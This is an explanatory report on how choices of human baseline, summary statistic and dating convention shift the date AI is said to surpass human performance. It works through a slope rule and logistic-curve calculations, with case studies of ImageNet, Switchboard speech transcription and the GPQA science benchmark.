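# How the choice of human baseline changes the date at which AI is said to pass human performance

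## What a human baseline is and how a crossing is dated

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems with one another, and often with people. The frontier score is the best score any AI system has reached on a benchmark by a given date. The human baseline is the score, rank or working time that stands for human performance on the same benchmark. The crossing date is the first date on which the frontier score equals or exceeds the human baseline. A crossing usually prompts a claim that AI has reached "human level".

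A benchmark can have several human baselines, such as one for ordinary adults and a higher one for specialists, and each has its own crossing date. The crossing span is the time between the crossing dates of a lower and a higher baseline. If the span is a few months, it hardly matters which baseline a headline uses, but if it is thirty years, "human level" could refer to dates decades apart.

Most frontier AI scores are public and easy to look up. Understanding a human baseline takes more reading, because whoever sets it has to choose which people to test, which questions to give them, which answer key to use and how to reduce the results to one number.

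In an invented example, ten people take a 20-question chemistry test and answer 5, 6, 7, 7, 8, 10, 11, 13, 17 and 18 questions correctly. Nobody solves one particular question, but at least one person solves each of the other 19. The frontier score starts at 40% and rises by two percentage points at the end of every month.

| Summary of the ten people | Human baseline | Frontier score reaches it in |
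|---|---|---|
| Median (midway between the fifth and sixth person) | 45% | month 3 |
| Mean | 51% | month 6 |
| 90th percentile (the ninth person from the bottom) | 85% | month 23 |
| Best person | 90% | month 25 |
| Pooled score (questions that at least one person solved) | 95% | month 28 |

All five numbers correctly describe the same ten people. AI passes the best person 22 months after it passes the median. For most of that time, a company could correctly claim that its system beats the typical test-taker, and a sceptic could correctly reply that it still loses to the best one.

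### The four choices

A human baseline also depends on who takes the test. If the two top scorers in the invented test were working chemists and the other eight were office workers, the chemists would average 87.5% and the office workers about 42%. Real baselines also draw on different groups of people, sometimes within one paper. *VISTA* (2026), a study of AI agents that work from images, compares its agent with people on four benchmarks. For ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar games that come without instructions, the human data come from a study of 486 members of the public. AI GameStore's organisers used 106 people from Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and Baby Vision's used 16 adults who all had at least a bachelor's degree. GameWorld has two human players, both computer science graduate students. One was a novice who had never seen the games, and the other was an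 expert who had studied the rules and practised the controls. *VISTA* uses the novice's results, so its human baseline for GameWorld is a single person.

Screening also changes whom a baseline represents. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, examined the human baselines of SuperGLUE, a set of ten English language-understanding tasks. For six of the ten, SuperGLUE's creators hired online workers, gave them a training round, and admitted to the main task only those who scored at or above the median. The leaderboard's human score for those tasks therefore represents the better-scoring half of the workers they hired. Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay also held down scores on one of the other tasks, where workers earned $3.60 an hour.

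Some researchers propose a standard reference population. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, suggest a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, use the whole world population. Nobody can test everyone, so they ask a language model to estimate how many people worldwide would answer each question correctly, based on the results and demographics of people who took a test. They check the method by predicting a full sample's results from a subgroup of it, and report low errors for the best version. This is a fair test of extrapolation within existing samples, but it cannot show that the estimates are accurate for people no test has reached.

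The choice of how to summarize human results is the one readers most easily miss, because a paper can change it without testing anyone new. ARC-AGI-3 is a recent example. Its scoring rewards players who need few moves, and its human baseline is a number of moves on each level. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, counts the benchmark as beaten when a system matches human efficiency on games it has never seen, averaged over all the private games. The baseline on each level was at first set by the second-best human, but on 14 April 2026 the foundation switched to the median human (*Workspace Optimization*, 2026). A median player needs at least as many moves as the second-best one, so the baseline became easier to match, or at best stayed the same, without any machine having improved. The same day, the foundation republished fifteen games and raised the most a system could earn on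 a level from 1.0 to 1.15 times the human baseline, so scores from before and after that date are not comparable. According to *VISTA*, the median covers only first-time players who completed the level, so people who gave up do not make the baseline easier to match.

Other benchmarks use the best attempt. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests judgement in designing AI experiments, recruited 24 people with relevant research experience, had at least two of them attempt each task, and used the best attempt on each task as the expert baseline. Such a baseline depends on how many people attempt each task, because the best of two experts scores lower on average than the best of twenty from the same pool. The best attempts may also come from different people, so there may be no single expert who matched the baseline on every task. Burnell and colleagues treat the median and the 99th percentile of their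 sample as separate thresholds. They mention the sample maximum as a somewhat stronger test, but warn that its uncertainty is hard to quantify.

SuperGLUE also uses majority vote, a summary that the table above leaves out. On most of its tasks, several workers answered each question and the most common answer counted as the human one, so one worker's mistake had no effect if the others answered correctly. For WiC, a task about word meanings, the 80% baseline is instead a plain average of individual scores, but the leaderboard shows both kinds of figure in one row. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI systems' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to give a reason whenever the human summary is neither the mean nor the same measure they used for the model. It also asks them to report how many people took part, their qualifications and how they were recruited.

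People rarely answer as many questions as machines do, because their time costs money. Declerck and colleagues found that the human baseline on BoolQ, a SuperGLUE task of yes-or-no questions, rests on 100 questions, about 3% of the test set, while the systems answered the whole set. The human score on BoolQ is 89.0%, and the five systems at the top of the overall leaderboard scored between 90.5% and 92.4% on the task. If the 100 questions were drawn at random, the standard 95% confidence interval for the human score runs from about 83% to 95%, which includes the scores of all five systems. The systems may well have been better than the workers, but a different 100 questions could have put the human score above all five.

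Sometimes the people answered different questions from the AI altogether. *CogArena* (2026) puts AI agents through behavioural experiments from psychology, and most of its human figures come from earlier published studies, whose participants did other versions of the tasks. In its visual recognition task, the new pictures are probably easier than the photographs in the original study. People would then probably do better on the new version than the baseline suggests, so an agent could pass the baseline without matching people on the same task. Where the data allow it, the human figure can be recomputed for the questions the AI answered. Baby Vision's 16 adults answered all 388 of its questions, but *VISTA* tests its agent on just 39 of them, 20 mazes and 19 line-tracing puzzles. *VISTA* therefore recomputes the human figure for that mix, from 95.0% on mazes and 89.5% on line-tracing, and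 gets 92.3%.

The answer key can also lower the human score. Declerck and colleagues quote a question that asks whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. The accompanying passage calls shower gel a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the key gives "true" as the right answer, so a careful reader is marked wrong. A system trained on thousands of similar questions may still give the expected answer, because it can pick up accidental patterns that link questions to expected answers. In the invented chemistry test, two wrong entries in the key would limit a person who knew every answer to 90%, the score of the best person in the table. For SQuAD1.1, a reading-comprehension benchmark, the key was itself a set of human answers. Its creators took one worker's answer to each question as the human prediction and marked it against the other workers' answers. If two workers chose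 different but defensible phrases, the mismatch could count as a human error, which is why Declerck and colleagues think the method probably understates what people can do.

Differences in the time limits, tools and number of attempts given to people and machines are a separate source of error. This report covers them only where they are needed to understand a figure.

### Where the crossing span comes from

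The practice of measuring how long AI takes to cross the human range goes back to a dispute about how fast it would do so. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had argued that the "village idiot" and Einstein are very close together on the scale of intelligence, with most of the scale below and above them both. If AI development follows that scale, a machine that matches a dull person will match a genius soon afterwards. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for evidence in skills where machines had already crossed the human range. The group's *The range of human intelligence* collects early cases and finds that most crossings took decades rather than months. Draughts programs, for example, went from challenging a respectable amateur in 1952 to beating the second-highest-rated player in history in 1994.

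In *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, Grace (2015) estimated that AI took about four decades to cross the human range in chess and about two in backgammon. She tentatively concluded that if narrow skills cross the human range slowly, general AI should also take some time to cross it. She doubted this conclusion for two reasons. Although the algorithms differed from game to game, the problems were similar enough that board games could all be exceptions. Progress in chess and Go might also have come mostly from faster hardware, while general AI might improve by other means.

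In 2020 the group turned these sketches into five case studies called "Time to cross human performance range", with Richard Korzekwa as primary author (AI Impacts, 2020). They covered English draughts, chess, Go, the video game StarCraft, and ImageNet, a contest in labelling photographs. The researchers used much the same procedure in each, choosing a measure of performance and setting a beginner level and a top human level on it. They then looked for the dates of the first serious program and the first program to pass each level, and calculated the time between them.

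The dispute was about the width of the human range, so it required two separate definitions. A single "human level" gives only one date, which cannot measure that width.

The two levels were hard to define for some tasks. Chess and Go already had rating systems that ran from novices to champions, but ImageNet had none. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) therefore used the median of five people, the researchers and a few friends, as its beginner level, and the better of two annotators in a published study as its trained level. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) sets its top level at "high professional" play, below the best player alive. The resulting spans were over 30 years for draughts, about 21 years for StarCraft, 3 years for ImageNet, and decades for chess and Go. These spans support the broad claim that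 machines took a generation to cross the human range in some skills. They are weaker evidence for ranking the skills, because the distance between "beginner" and "top" differs from case to case.

For some skills, no record shows when AI reached the lower level. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project that began from an AI Impacts research prompt, notes that developers tested poker programs almost exclusively against professionals and other programs. To date the lower crossing in one form of the game, the project had to rely on a description of a 1997 program as "better than average". Its count of 18 years from then to an unbeatable program in 2015 therefore depends on that description.

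### Which date counts

Developers often announce a score before the public can use the system that earned it, and an outside body may confirm the score even later, or never. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) dates the score of OpenAI's o3 model on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, to December 2024, when OpenAI announced it. OpenAI did not release o3 to the public until April 2025, so dating the crossing by release would put it four months later.

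From here on, this report dates each crossing by its announcement and adds the release date where the two differ by more than a month. It uses announcements because nearly every score has one, while many scores are never checked by outsiders, but the announced figure is often the developer's own. Margondai and colleagues point out that developers themselves reported most of the strongest headline crossings, and give more weight to exceptions such as Google DeepMind's officially certified gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. If a later check lowers an announced score below the baseline, the crossing date has to change.

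Even with a settled convention, dating a crossing requires identifying the first system to pass the baseline. For the trained human level on ImageNet, an error rate of 5.1%, AI Impacts cites a Microsoft system from December 2015 with an error rate of about 4.5%. But *AI Performance on Human Tasks* reports that Microsoft had already reached 4.94% in February of that year. The earlier date doesn't change AI Impacts' three-year span, which was counted in whole years, but it would make a span counted in months ten months shorter.

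## How a change of baseline moves the date

In the invented chemistry test, the frontier score rose by two points a month, so adding two points to the human baseline postponed the crossing by a month. Real frontier scores rise at different speeds, so the same change of baseline can move the crossing date by days on one benchmark and by years on another. A short calculation gives the size of the shift, and two older benchmarks, one for labelling photographs and one for transcribing telephone calls, can be used to check it because researchers published more than one human figure for each.

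### The slope rule

Let F(t) be the frontier score at time t, and h the human baseline. The crossing date is the value of t that solves F(t) = h. If the baseline changes by a small amount Δh, the crossing date moves by about

Δt ≈ Δh / F′(t)

where F′(t) is the slope of the frontier at the crossing, meaning the number of points it gains per year. Some benchmarks report error rates instead of scores. On those the frontier falls, and the slope is the number of points it loses per year.

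When the best AI score on a test rises 30 points a year, raising the human baseline by one point delays the crossing date by about 12 days. If one group of specialists averages 65% on the test and another averages 81%, the 16-point gap moves the date by a little over six months. When the AI score rises only 3 points a year, each point moves the date by four months, and the same two groups give crossing dates more than five years apart. Researchers therefore need to measure human performance more carefully when AI is improving slowly. A five-point error in the baseline moves the date by two months at the faster rate and by 20 months at the slower one.

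The rule needs the slope near the crossing, which can be far from the long-run average. For Switchboard, a test of transcribing telephone conversations, *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015) gives machine error rates of 43% in 1995, 19.3% in 2000 and 8.0% for IBM's own new system. The frontier fell by almost five points a year over the first five years and by about three-quarters of a point a year over the next fifteen. One point of baseline was worth about two and a half months in the late 1990s and about 16 months afterwards. (If the frontier is a length of task that keeps doubling at a steady pace, the same rule applies to its logarithm, and the ratio of the two baselines sets the shift.)

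### Near the ceiling

No score can rise in a straight line for ever. On many benchmarks the frontier climbs slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it runs out of questions to gain. The usual description of such a path is the logistic curve:

F(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t0)))

L is the ceiling that the score approaches, k sets how steep the curve is, and t0 is the date on which the frontier reaches half of L. Setting F(t) equal to h and solving for t gives the crossing date:

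t = t0 + (1/k) ln(h / (L − h))

The ceiling is often below 100% because answer keys contain mistakes and experts disagree. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) judged about 12% of the original labels in one widely used set of photographs to be incorrect.

If L = 1 and k = 2 a year, the frontier gains 50 points a year at its fastest. For a baseline of 0.65, the logarithm is ln(0.65/0.35), or about 0.62. For 0.81, it is ln(0.81/0.19), or about 1.45. Dividing the difference of 0.83 by k gives 0.42 years, so raising the baseline from 65% to 81% postpones the crossing by about five months. The table gives the crossing dates for several baselines, with the same k and two different ceilings.

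| Human baseline | Months after t0, if L = 1 | Months after t0, if L = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 3.7 | 4.6 |
| 81% | 8.7 | 10.5 |
| 90% | 13.2 | 17.3 |
| 94% | 16.5 | 27.3 |
| 95% | 17.7 | never |

Each additional point takes longer to gain near the ceiling. With a ceiling of 100%, going from 95% to 99% takes almost ten months, twice as long as going from 65% to 81%. With a ceiling of 95%, the frontier gets ever closer to a baseline of 95% but never reaches it, and the formula for the crossing date involves a division by zero. People can still score 95% or more on such a benchmark, for instance if they answer a small sample of questions that happens to include few faulty ones. A forecaster who then assumes a ceiling of 100% (L = 1) will predict a crossing that never happens. Even when the baseline is one point below the true ceiling, the same assumption makes the forecast almost 11 months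 too early.

### The frontier moves in steps

The smooth curve is an approximation. A frontier score changes only when somebody announces a better system, so its graph rises in steps.

Suppose the best system scores 62% in January, a rival announces 83% in March, and nobody does better until a system scores 90% in March of the following year. Baselines of 65% and 81% are 16 points apart but share a crossing date, because the first jump passes both. Baselines of 82% and 84% are only two points apart, and their crossing dates are a year apart. A smooth line through the same scores would have put the first pair about eight months apart and the second pair about one month apart. (On GPQA, the science benchmark, one jump of this kind passed several human baselines.)

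The slope rule therefore works best when baselines are several steps apart. For closer baselines, the only reliable method is to list the announcements in order and find the first one that reaches each baseline.

### From sampling error to an interval of dates

A baseline measured on few questions, like the human score on BoolQ, has a wide margin of error. For a baseline h measured on n questions, the standard error is about √(h(1 − h)/n), and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way. A baseline of 65% measured on 200 questions has an interval from about 58% to 72%. Dividing the margin of error by the frontier's yearly gain gives the uncertainty in the crossing date, which is about two and a half months either way if the frontier gains 30 points a year and more than two years either way if it gains 3.

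If the frontier follows a logistic curve, uncertainty in the baseline gives a range of crossing dates that is uneven around the central date. With a ceiling of L = 1 and a growth rate of k = 2, a baseline of 90%, plus or minus five points, puts the crossing up to three months earlier or four and a half months later than the central date. With L = 0.95, the range has no latest date, because the frontier never reaches the baseline's upper bound of 95%. If the frontier rises in steps, the dates for the lower and upper bounds can be the same or years apart.

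This calculation accounts only for chance in which questions people answered. When the baseline is a single person, adding questions will not show how someone else would have scored.

### ImageNet

The ImageNet contest gave entrants a list of 1,000 categories and five guesses for each photograph. The error rate is the share of photographs for which none of the five guesses matches the answer key. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports the error rates of two people who were given the same task. Andrej Karpathy, one of the paper's authors, practised on 500 images, labelled 1,500 test images, and had an error rate of 5.1%. The second annotator practised on 100 images, labelled 258, and had an error rate of 12.0%.

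Practice probably explains much of the gap. Nearly half of the second annotator's mistakes came from not noticing that the right category was on the list, compared with about a quarter of Karpathy's. The gap also appears on the 204 images that both people labelled, so it does not come from harder photographs. Only Karpathy was right on 19 of them, and only the second annotator on six.

AI passed the second annotator in 2013, when the company Clarifai won the contest with an error rate of 11.7%, or 11.2% with extra training data. GoogLeNet, Google's winning system of 2014, reached 6.7% and was still behind Karpathy. In February 2015, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) reported 4.94% in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, to their knowledge the first result to surpass human performance on the task. The crossing span between the two annotators is therefore one to about two years, depending on when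 in 2013 Clarifai's result is dated. The slope rule gives a consistent estimate of 1.4 years, because the winning error rate fell by five points between the 2013 and 2014 contests and the annotators are 6.9 points apart.

AI Impacts also took Karpathy as its upper baseline, but got three years because it left out the second annotator. Its lower baseline was 81% accuracy (19% error), the median of five informal testers who scored between 74% and 89%. The University of Toronto's SuperVision system, better known as AlexNet, passed that baseline in 2012 with 15.3% error. The next table compares all of these human figures with the machine results.

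| Human figure | Error rate | First machine result to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-scoring of AI Impacts' five testers | 26% | 2011 (25.8%) |
| Median of the five | 19% | 2012 (15.3%) |
| Second annotator | 12.0% | 2013 (11.2%) |
| Highest-scoring of the five | 11% | 2014 (6.7%) |
| Karpathy | 5.1% | February 2015 (4.94%) |

With Karpathy as the upper baseline, the span is one to four calendar years, depending on the lower baseline. The 2011 date is the least exact, because the contest changed some of its categories before 2012. In the table, the best of AI Impacts' informal testers did slightly better than the second annotator, whom Russakovsky and colleagues count as an expert. The comparison is rough because the informal testers had no time limit, but it suggests that words like "untrained" and "expert" are not a reliable way to rank baselines.

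The median of five people is a weak measurement, but the date AI Impacts took from it is fairly secure. The best error rate fell from 25.8% in the 2011 contest to 15.3% in 2012, so any baseline from 16% to 25% gives the same year. Karpathy's figure is a much better measurement, but its date is less secure. His 5.1% error rate on 1,500 images has a 95% interval from about 4.0% to 6.2%. A result of 5.98% from the Chinese company Baidu, which came out between the 2014 contest and February 2015, was already below the upper end. No system passed the lower end until December 2015, when Microsoft's ResNet reached 3.57%. The system of February 2015 beat Karpathy by less than a fifth of a point, and would not have passed him if he had labelled three more images correctly. The second annotator labelled only 258 images, so the interval runs from about 8% to 16%, and the crossing could fall in any year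 from 2012 to 2014.

Russakovsky and colleagues also calculated a more demanding human baseline. They counted an answer on the 204 shared images as correct if either person got it right, which lowered the error rate to 2.4%. The contest's winning error rate first fell below that in 2017, when it was 2.25%, according to the table of winners in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). The 2017 date is very uncertain because the pooled score rests on only five missed images, but it is based on the same two people as the 2013 and 2015 dates. The textbook calls ResNet the first system to beat a trained human, but its table lists only each year's contest winner, so it omits the February 2015 result.

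Using specialists as the baseline could also have moved the date. More than a third of Karpathy's mistakes involved confusing closely related categories, such as the more than 120 kinds of dog in the dataset, and Russakovsky and colleagues expected specialists to make far fewer of these mistakes. Kaiming He and colleagues warned that their result did not show that machine vision was better than human vision in general, because their system still failed on some images that people find easy.

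### Switchboard

Switchboard consists of recorded telephone conversations between strangers. The standard test set also includes CallHome, which consists of calls between friends and relatives. Researchers score a transcript by its word error rate, which is the number of words the transcriber replaced, left out or added, divided by the number of words in the reference transcript.

For years researchers cited a human error rate of about 4%. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, traced this figure to a "personal communication" and found no firm source behind it, so they took their own measurement. Microsoft was already sending recordings to a commercial transcription firm every week, and one week the team added the test recordings without comment. One transcriber worked from scratch and a second listened and corrected errors.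 The result was 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome. Microsoft's system had error rates of 5.8% and 11.0%, and in October 2016 the team claimed human parity. (These machine figures come from a revision of February 2017.)

In March 2017, Saon, Kurata and colleagues, at IBM and its transcription supplier Appen, disputed the claim in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*. Three Appen transcribers played the audio three or four times and spent 12 to 14 hours on each hour of speech, and a senior colleague then checked their work. After checking, the best of the three had an error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome. IBM's system had error rates of 5.5% and 10.3%. Both results were better than Microsoft's, but Saon and colleagues concluded that machines had not reached parity on Switchboard and were far from it on CallHome.

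| Human figure | Switchboard | First reached | CallHome | First reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's transcription firm | 5.9% | October 2016 | 11.3% | October 2016 |
| IBM, median transcriber before checking | 5.7% | March 2017 | 8.0% | between March 2017 and May 2021 |
| IBM, best transcriber after checking | 5.1% | August 2017 | 6.8% | May 2021 |
| Older estimate | about 4% | not by May 2021 | none | none |

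Microsoft matched the lower Switchboard figure in August 2017, when *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2017) reported 5.1%. The crossing dates for the two companies' baselines are therefore ten months apart on Switchboard, compared with more than four and a half years on CallHome. The first system to match IBM's 6.8% on CallHome was also from IBM, and Tüske, Saon and Kingsbury (2021) described it in May 2021 in *On the limit of English conversational speech recognition*. The two companies' human figures differ by 4.5 points on CallHome and 0.8 on Switchboard. Saon and colleagues attribute the larger gap to omissions, since their best transcriber left out far fewer words than Microsoft's transcribers.

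Both companies' measurements of people were valid. Microsoft's figure describes professionals doing an ordinary week's work, which is the right comparison for a customer choosing between a machine and a transcription service. IBM's describes what a good transcriber can do with more time and a second listener. Xiong and colleagues accepted IBM's figure in their 2017 paper and concluded that human performance is a range that depends on effort. Studies of another test set found error rates of 4.1% to 4.5% for extremely careful transcripts and 9.6% for quick ones. If those rates held for Switchboard, machines would have passed quick transcribers in May 2015, when IBM's system reached 8.0%, and would still have been short of the more careful end of the range in 2021.

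IBM's baseline also depends on how one summarises the results of three transcribers. Saon and colleagues compared their system, which had an error rate of 5.5%, with the best transcriber after checking, and concluded that it had not passed human performance. If they had used the median transcriber before checking, whose error rate was 5.7%, the same result would have counted as passing.

Switchboard also shows how the slope rule can fail as a forecast. The best error rate fell from 8.0% in May 2015 to 5.8% in October 2016, or about 1.6 points a year. Careful transcribers make 0.8 points fewer errors than Microsoft's transcribers. At the October 2016 slope, machines would have closed that gap in about six months, but they took ten. The same slope would have brought them to the old 4% figure in about 14 months, in December 2017, but Tüske and colleagues' best system was still at 4.3% in May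 2021. Progress had slowed to about a fifth of a point a year, as the logistic curve predicts near a ceiling. At that pace, changing the baseline by one-tenth of a point moves the date by about six months.

The slowdown also widens the range of dates that sampling error allows. The Switchboard part of the test has about 21,400 words. If every word were an independent trial, each human error rate would be uncertain by about 0.3 percentage points either way. The real uncertainty is larger, because the words come from only 40 speakers and one unclear speaker can cause many errors. Even with the 0.3-point margin, the crossing date for Microsoft's 5.9% ranges from September 2016 to March 2017. The early end comes from *The Microsoft 2016 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (2016), in which the same team reported 6.2% a month before its parity claim. For IBM's 5.1%, the range begins in August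 2017 and could extend to May 2021.

By 2021 the best system's error rate on Switchboard was well below IBM's figure for humans, but Tüske and colleagues did not treat this as proof that the system transcribed better than people. Most of the speakers in the test (36 of 40, by Saon and colleagues' count) also appear in the training data, and the team had tuned some of the system's settings on the test itself. They also suspected that the human error rate was too high. On two less-used test sets, from 2002 and 2004, their system had error rates of 6.3% and 5.2%, against human rates of 6.0% and 4.7%. By that comparison, the best system still had not matched careful transcribers more than four years after the first claim of parity.

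## Question checkers and recruited specialists

Microsoft and IBM measured human transcribers on a test that already existed. The makers of newer question-and-answer benchmarks often take their human score from validators, the people who answer the questions to check that they are sound. This takes little extra work, because somebody has to check the questions anyway. But the makers may also keep or drop a question because of how the validators answered it, which ties the human score to the choice of questions.

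The often-quoted science benchmark GPQA has six human figures in circulation, from 22% to 81%. Four of them could be taken for the score of a "PhD-level expert".

### Who wrote GPQA and who checked it

David Rein and colleagues published GPQA, short for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A", in November 2023. Its standard set has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options, so random guessing gives 25%. Specialists in the three sciences wrote the questions, aiming for ones that a person could not answer just by searching the web. One question gives the lifetimes of two quantum states and asks which of four energy differences would be large enough to tell the states apart. A person can find the formula by searching, but only if they know which one they need.

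Two kinds of validator then answered the questions. Specialists, who had a PhD in the question's field or were working towards one, scored 65%. Non-specialists scored 34%, although they could use the web freely and spent more than 30 minutes on average, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). They also had PhDs or were working towards them, but in other fields, and they had an incentive to do well. The 34% is therefore a baseline for clever, motivated people with a search engine, and ordinary adults would probably score closer to 25%.

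The third figure, 74%, comes from the same specialists but, as Margondai and colleagues describe it, excludes errors that the specialists themselves later recognized. This makes it useful for judging the questions, because if a specialist picks the wrong option and then agrees with the official answer, the question is probably sound and the specialist made a mistake. As a baseline for AI, 74% favors the humans, because models get no credit for wrong answers they would later retract. The specialists' actual score, 65%, is the fairer comparison with a model's raw score.

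### How the Diamond subset was chosen

Most AI scores on GPQA now come from a subset of 198 questions called GPQA Diamond. According to *GPQA Diamond* (2026), a leaderboard from the AI testing company Vals AI, the subset consists of questions that the specialist validators answered correctly but no more than one of three non-specialists did. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, which has collected human scores for many benchmarks, lists the validators' results on this subset as 81.2% for specialists and 21.9% for non-specialists.

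Neither figure is an independent measurement, because the validators' answers helped decide which questions are in the subset. Suppose every specialist has a 65% chance of getting any question right, and a benchmark keeps only the questions that two specialists both got right. Those two score 100% on the remaining questions. A third specialist, who wasn't involved in the selection, would still be expected to score 65%, because which questions were kept depended only on luck. Real questions differ in difficulty, and this kind of selection tends to keep the ones specialists find easier, so the third specialist would probably score somewhat above 65%, but the validators' own score would still be too high.

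The rule must be more complicated than Vals AI describes. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) also says that Diamond requires correct answers from both specialists, but that would put the specialists at 100%, and they got almost one answer in five wrong. The most likely explanation is that the subset also includes some questions that a specialist answered incorrectly before recognising the mistake, the same allowance that turns 65% into 74% on the wider set. If so, the 81.2% score combines questions that both specialists had to answer correctly with questions that were included despite a specialist's mistake.

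The non-specialists' 21.9% is stranger because it is below the 25% expected from guessing. This may be because the wrong options mislead people. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* notes that GPQA's writers designed these options to attract non-experts. But the selection rule alone could produce a score this low.

If three people each have a 34% chance of answering any question correctly, the chance that all three get a question wrong is 0.66³, or about 0.29. The chance that exactly one gets it right is 3 × 0.34 × 0.66², or about 0.44. The rule keeps only these two kinds of question, so the share of kept questions with one right answer is 0.44 / (0.29 + 0.44), or about 0.61. Each of those questions has one right answer out of three, so the group scores about 20% on the subset. Their score falls from 34% only because the rule removes the questions on which they did best. For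 three people who guess every answer, the same calculation gives 17%.

So 21.9% is roughly what one would expect from people who score 34% on the wider set. It does not show that non-specialists are really worse than chance at these 198 questions, and a new group of them would probably score higher.

### The specialists OpenAI recruited

In *Learning to reason with LLMs*, its 12 September 2024 announcement of the o1 model, OpenAI reports that it took a new measurement by recruiting experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab lists the experts' score as 69.7%.

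This is the only one of the three Diamond figures that comes from people who had no part in choosing the questions. It is much closer to the 65% specialists scored on the wider set than to the 81.2% they scored on Diamond, as one would expect if the selection had inflated the validators' score. The recruits may also have been less able or less careful than the validators. OpenAI's announcement gives no way to tell, and it does not report how many people took part, how long they had or whether they could use the web.

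OpenAI's figure of 69.7% equals 138 correct answers out of 198, which would be consistent with one person answering each question, though other designs could give the same percentage. If OpenAI used that design, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 63% to 76%. The validators' 81.2% falls outside that range, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between the two groups.

The 69.7% figure is the best of the six to compare with AI scores on Diamond, although its documentation is thin. The 81.2% figure is better read as a cautious upper estimate of a specialist's score.

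### When AI passed each figure

The table shows the first model to score above each human figure with one attempt per question. It uses the developers' announced scores, except for GPT-4, whose score dates from GPQA's publication.

| Human figure | People and questions | First model above it | Crossing date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21.9% | Non-specialist validators, Diamond | None needed, since guessing gives 25% | No meaningful date |
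| 34% | Non-specialist validators, wider set | GPT-4, 39% | November 2023 |
| 65% | Specialist validators, wider set | o1-preview, 73.3% | September 2024 |
| 69.7% | OpenAI's recruits, Diamond | o1-preview, 73.3% | September 2024 |
| 74% | Specialist validators, wider set, without the mistakes they later recognised | o1, 77.3% | September 2024 (released December 2024) |
| 81.2% | Specialist validators, Diamond | o3, 87.7% | December 2024 (released April 2025) |

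The rows for 65% and 74% compare a human score on the wider set with an AI score on Diamond, because developers report their scores on Diamond. The comparison is loose, but it is the one people usually make.

The three middle figures do share a date, because OpenAI announced o1 and an early version, o1-preview, on the same day. Between them, the two models passed all three. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-4o, had scored 50.6%, and the best rival that year on Vals AI's list, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 59.3%. Any baseline from about 60% to 77% therefore gives September 2024, and that range includes the whole confidence interval around the recruits' 69.7%.

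o1 fell short of 81.2%, scoring 78.0% even when its answer was the most common one from 64 attempts. *o1 Turns Pro* reports that o1 pro mode, which uses more computing power, reached 79%. In December 2024, OpenAI announced a score of 87.7% for o3, well above 81.2%. The crossing span between 65% and 81.2% is therefore about three months. The frontier score rose almost 49 points in 13 months, from GPT-4's 39% to o3's 87.7%. At that average pace, the slope rule would have put the two dates a little over four months apart.

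Epoch AI, a research organisation, compared the Diamond scores developers announced for eight models released up to 2025 with results from its own tests, and found no statistically significant differences. The gaps ranged from 0.2 to 2.8 points. The standard errors were two to three points, so the comparison could have missed a modest exaggeration, but not one large enough to change most rows of the table.

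The row for 74% is the exception, because Vals AI measured o1 at 73.2%. *Improvement in reasoning performance of LLMs over time* (2026), a chemistry blogger's summary of Epoch AI's results, gives o1 76% at a medium setting, whereas OpenAI had used the highest setting. If Vals AI is right, the crossing of 74% moves to December 2024, the same date as the crossing of 81.2%. The 81.2% crossing looks safer, because Vals AI measured o3 at 84.1%, about six questions above the human figure.

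The dates would be further apart if they were based on each model's release instead of its announcement. ChatGPT subscribers could use o1-preview the day it was announced, so the dates for 65% and 69.7% would stay in September 2024. The full o1 came out in December, which would make the date for 74% three months later. o3 came out in April 2025, so the span from 65% to 81.2% would reach seven months. Choosing between announcement and release affects the dates more here than choosing between the specialists' 65% and their 74%.

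Majority voting could also change the date. It raised GPT-4o from 50.6% to 56.1%, and a table that included majority-vote scores might show a model passing 65% before September 2024. OpenAI's majority-vote figures call for caution, because it lists o1-preview at 78.3% with 64 attempts, but the model's scores for the three sciences imply an overall score of about 74%.

GPT-4 came out in March 2023, eight months before GPQA, so the lowest human figure, the non-specialists' 34%, was already below what the best AI could score when Rein and colleagues published it. November 2023 is when somebody first gave a model the test. AI then took 13 months to go from just above skilled non-specialists to above every published figure for specialists.

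Today the highest published Diamond score is about 96%. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, another independent leaderboard, lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%. Scores may have little room left to rise, since specialists who rechecked the subset for *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) disagreed with the question writers on seven of the 198 answers. Vals AI no longer runs new models on the benchmark because so many score close to the top.

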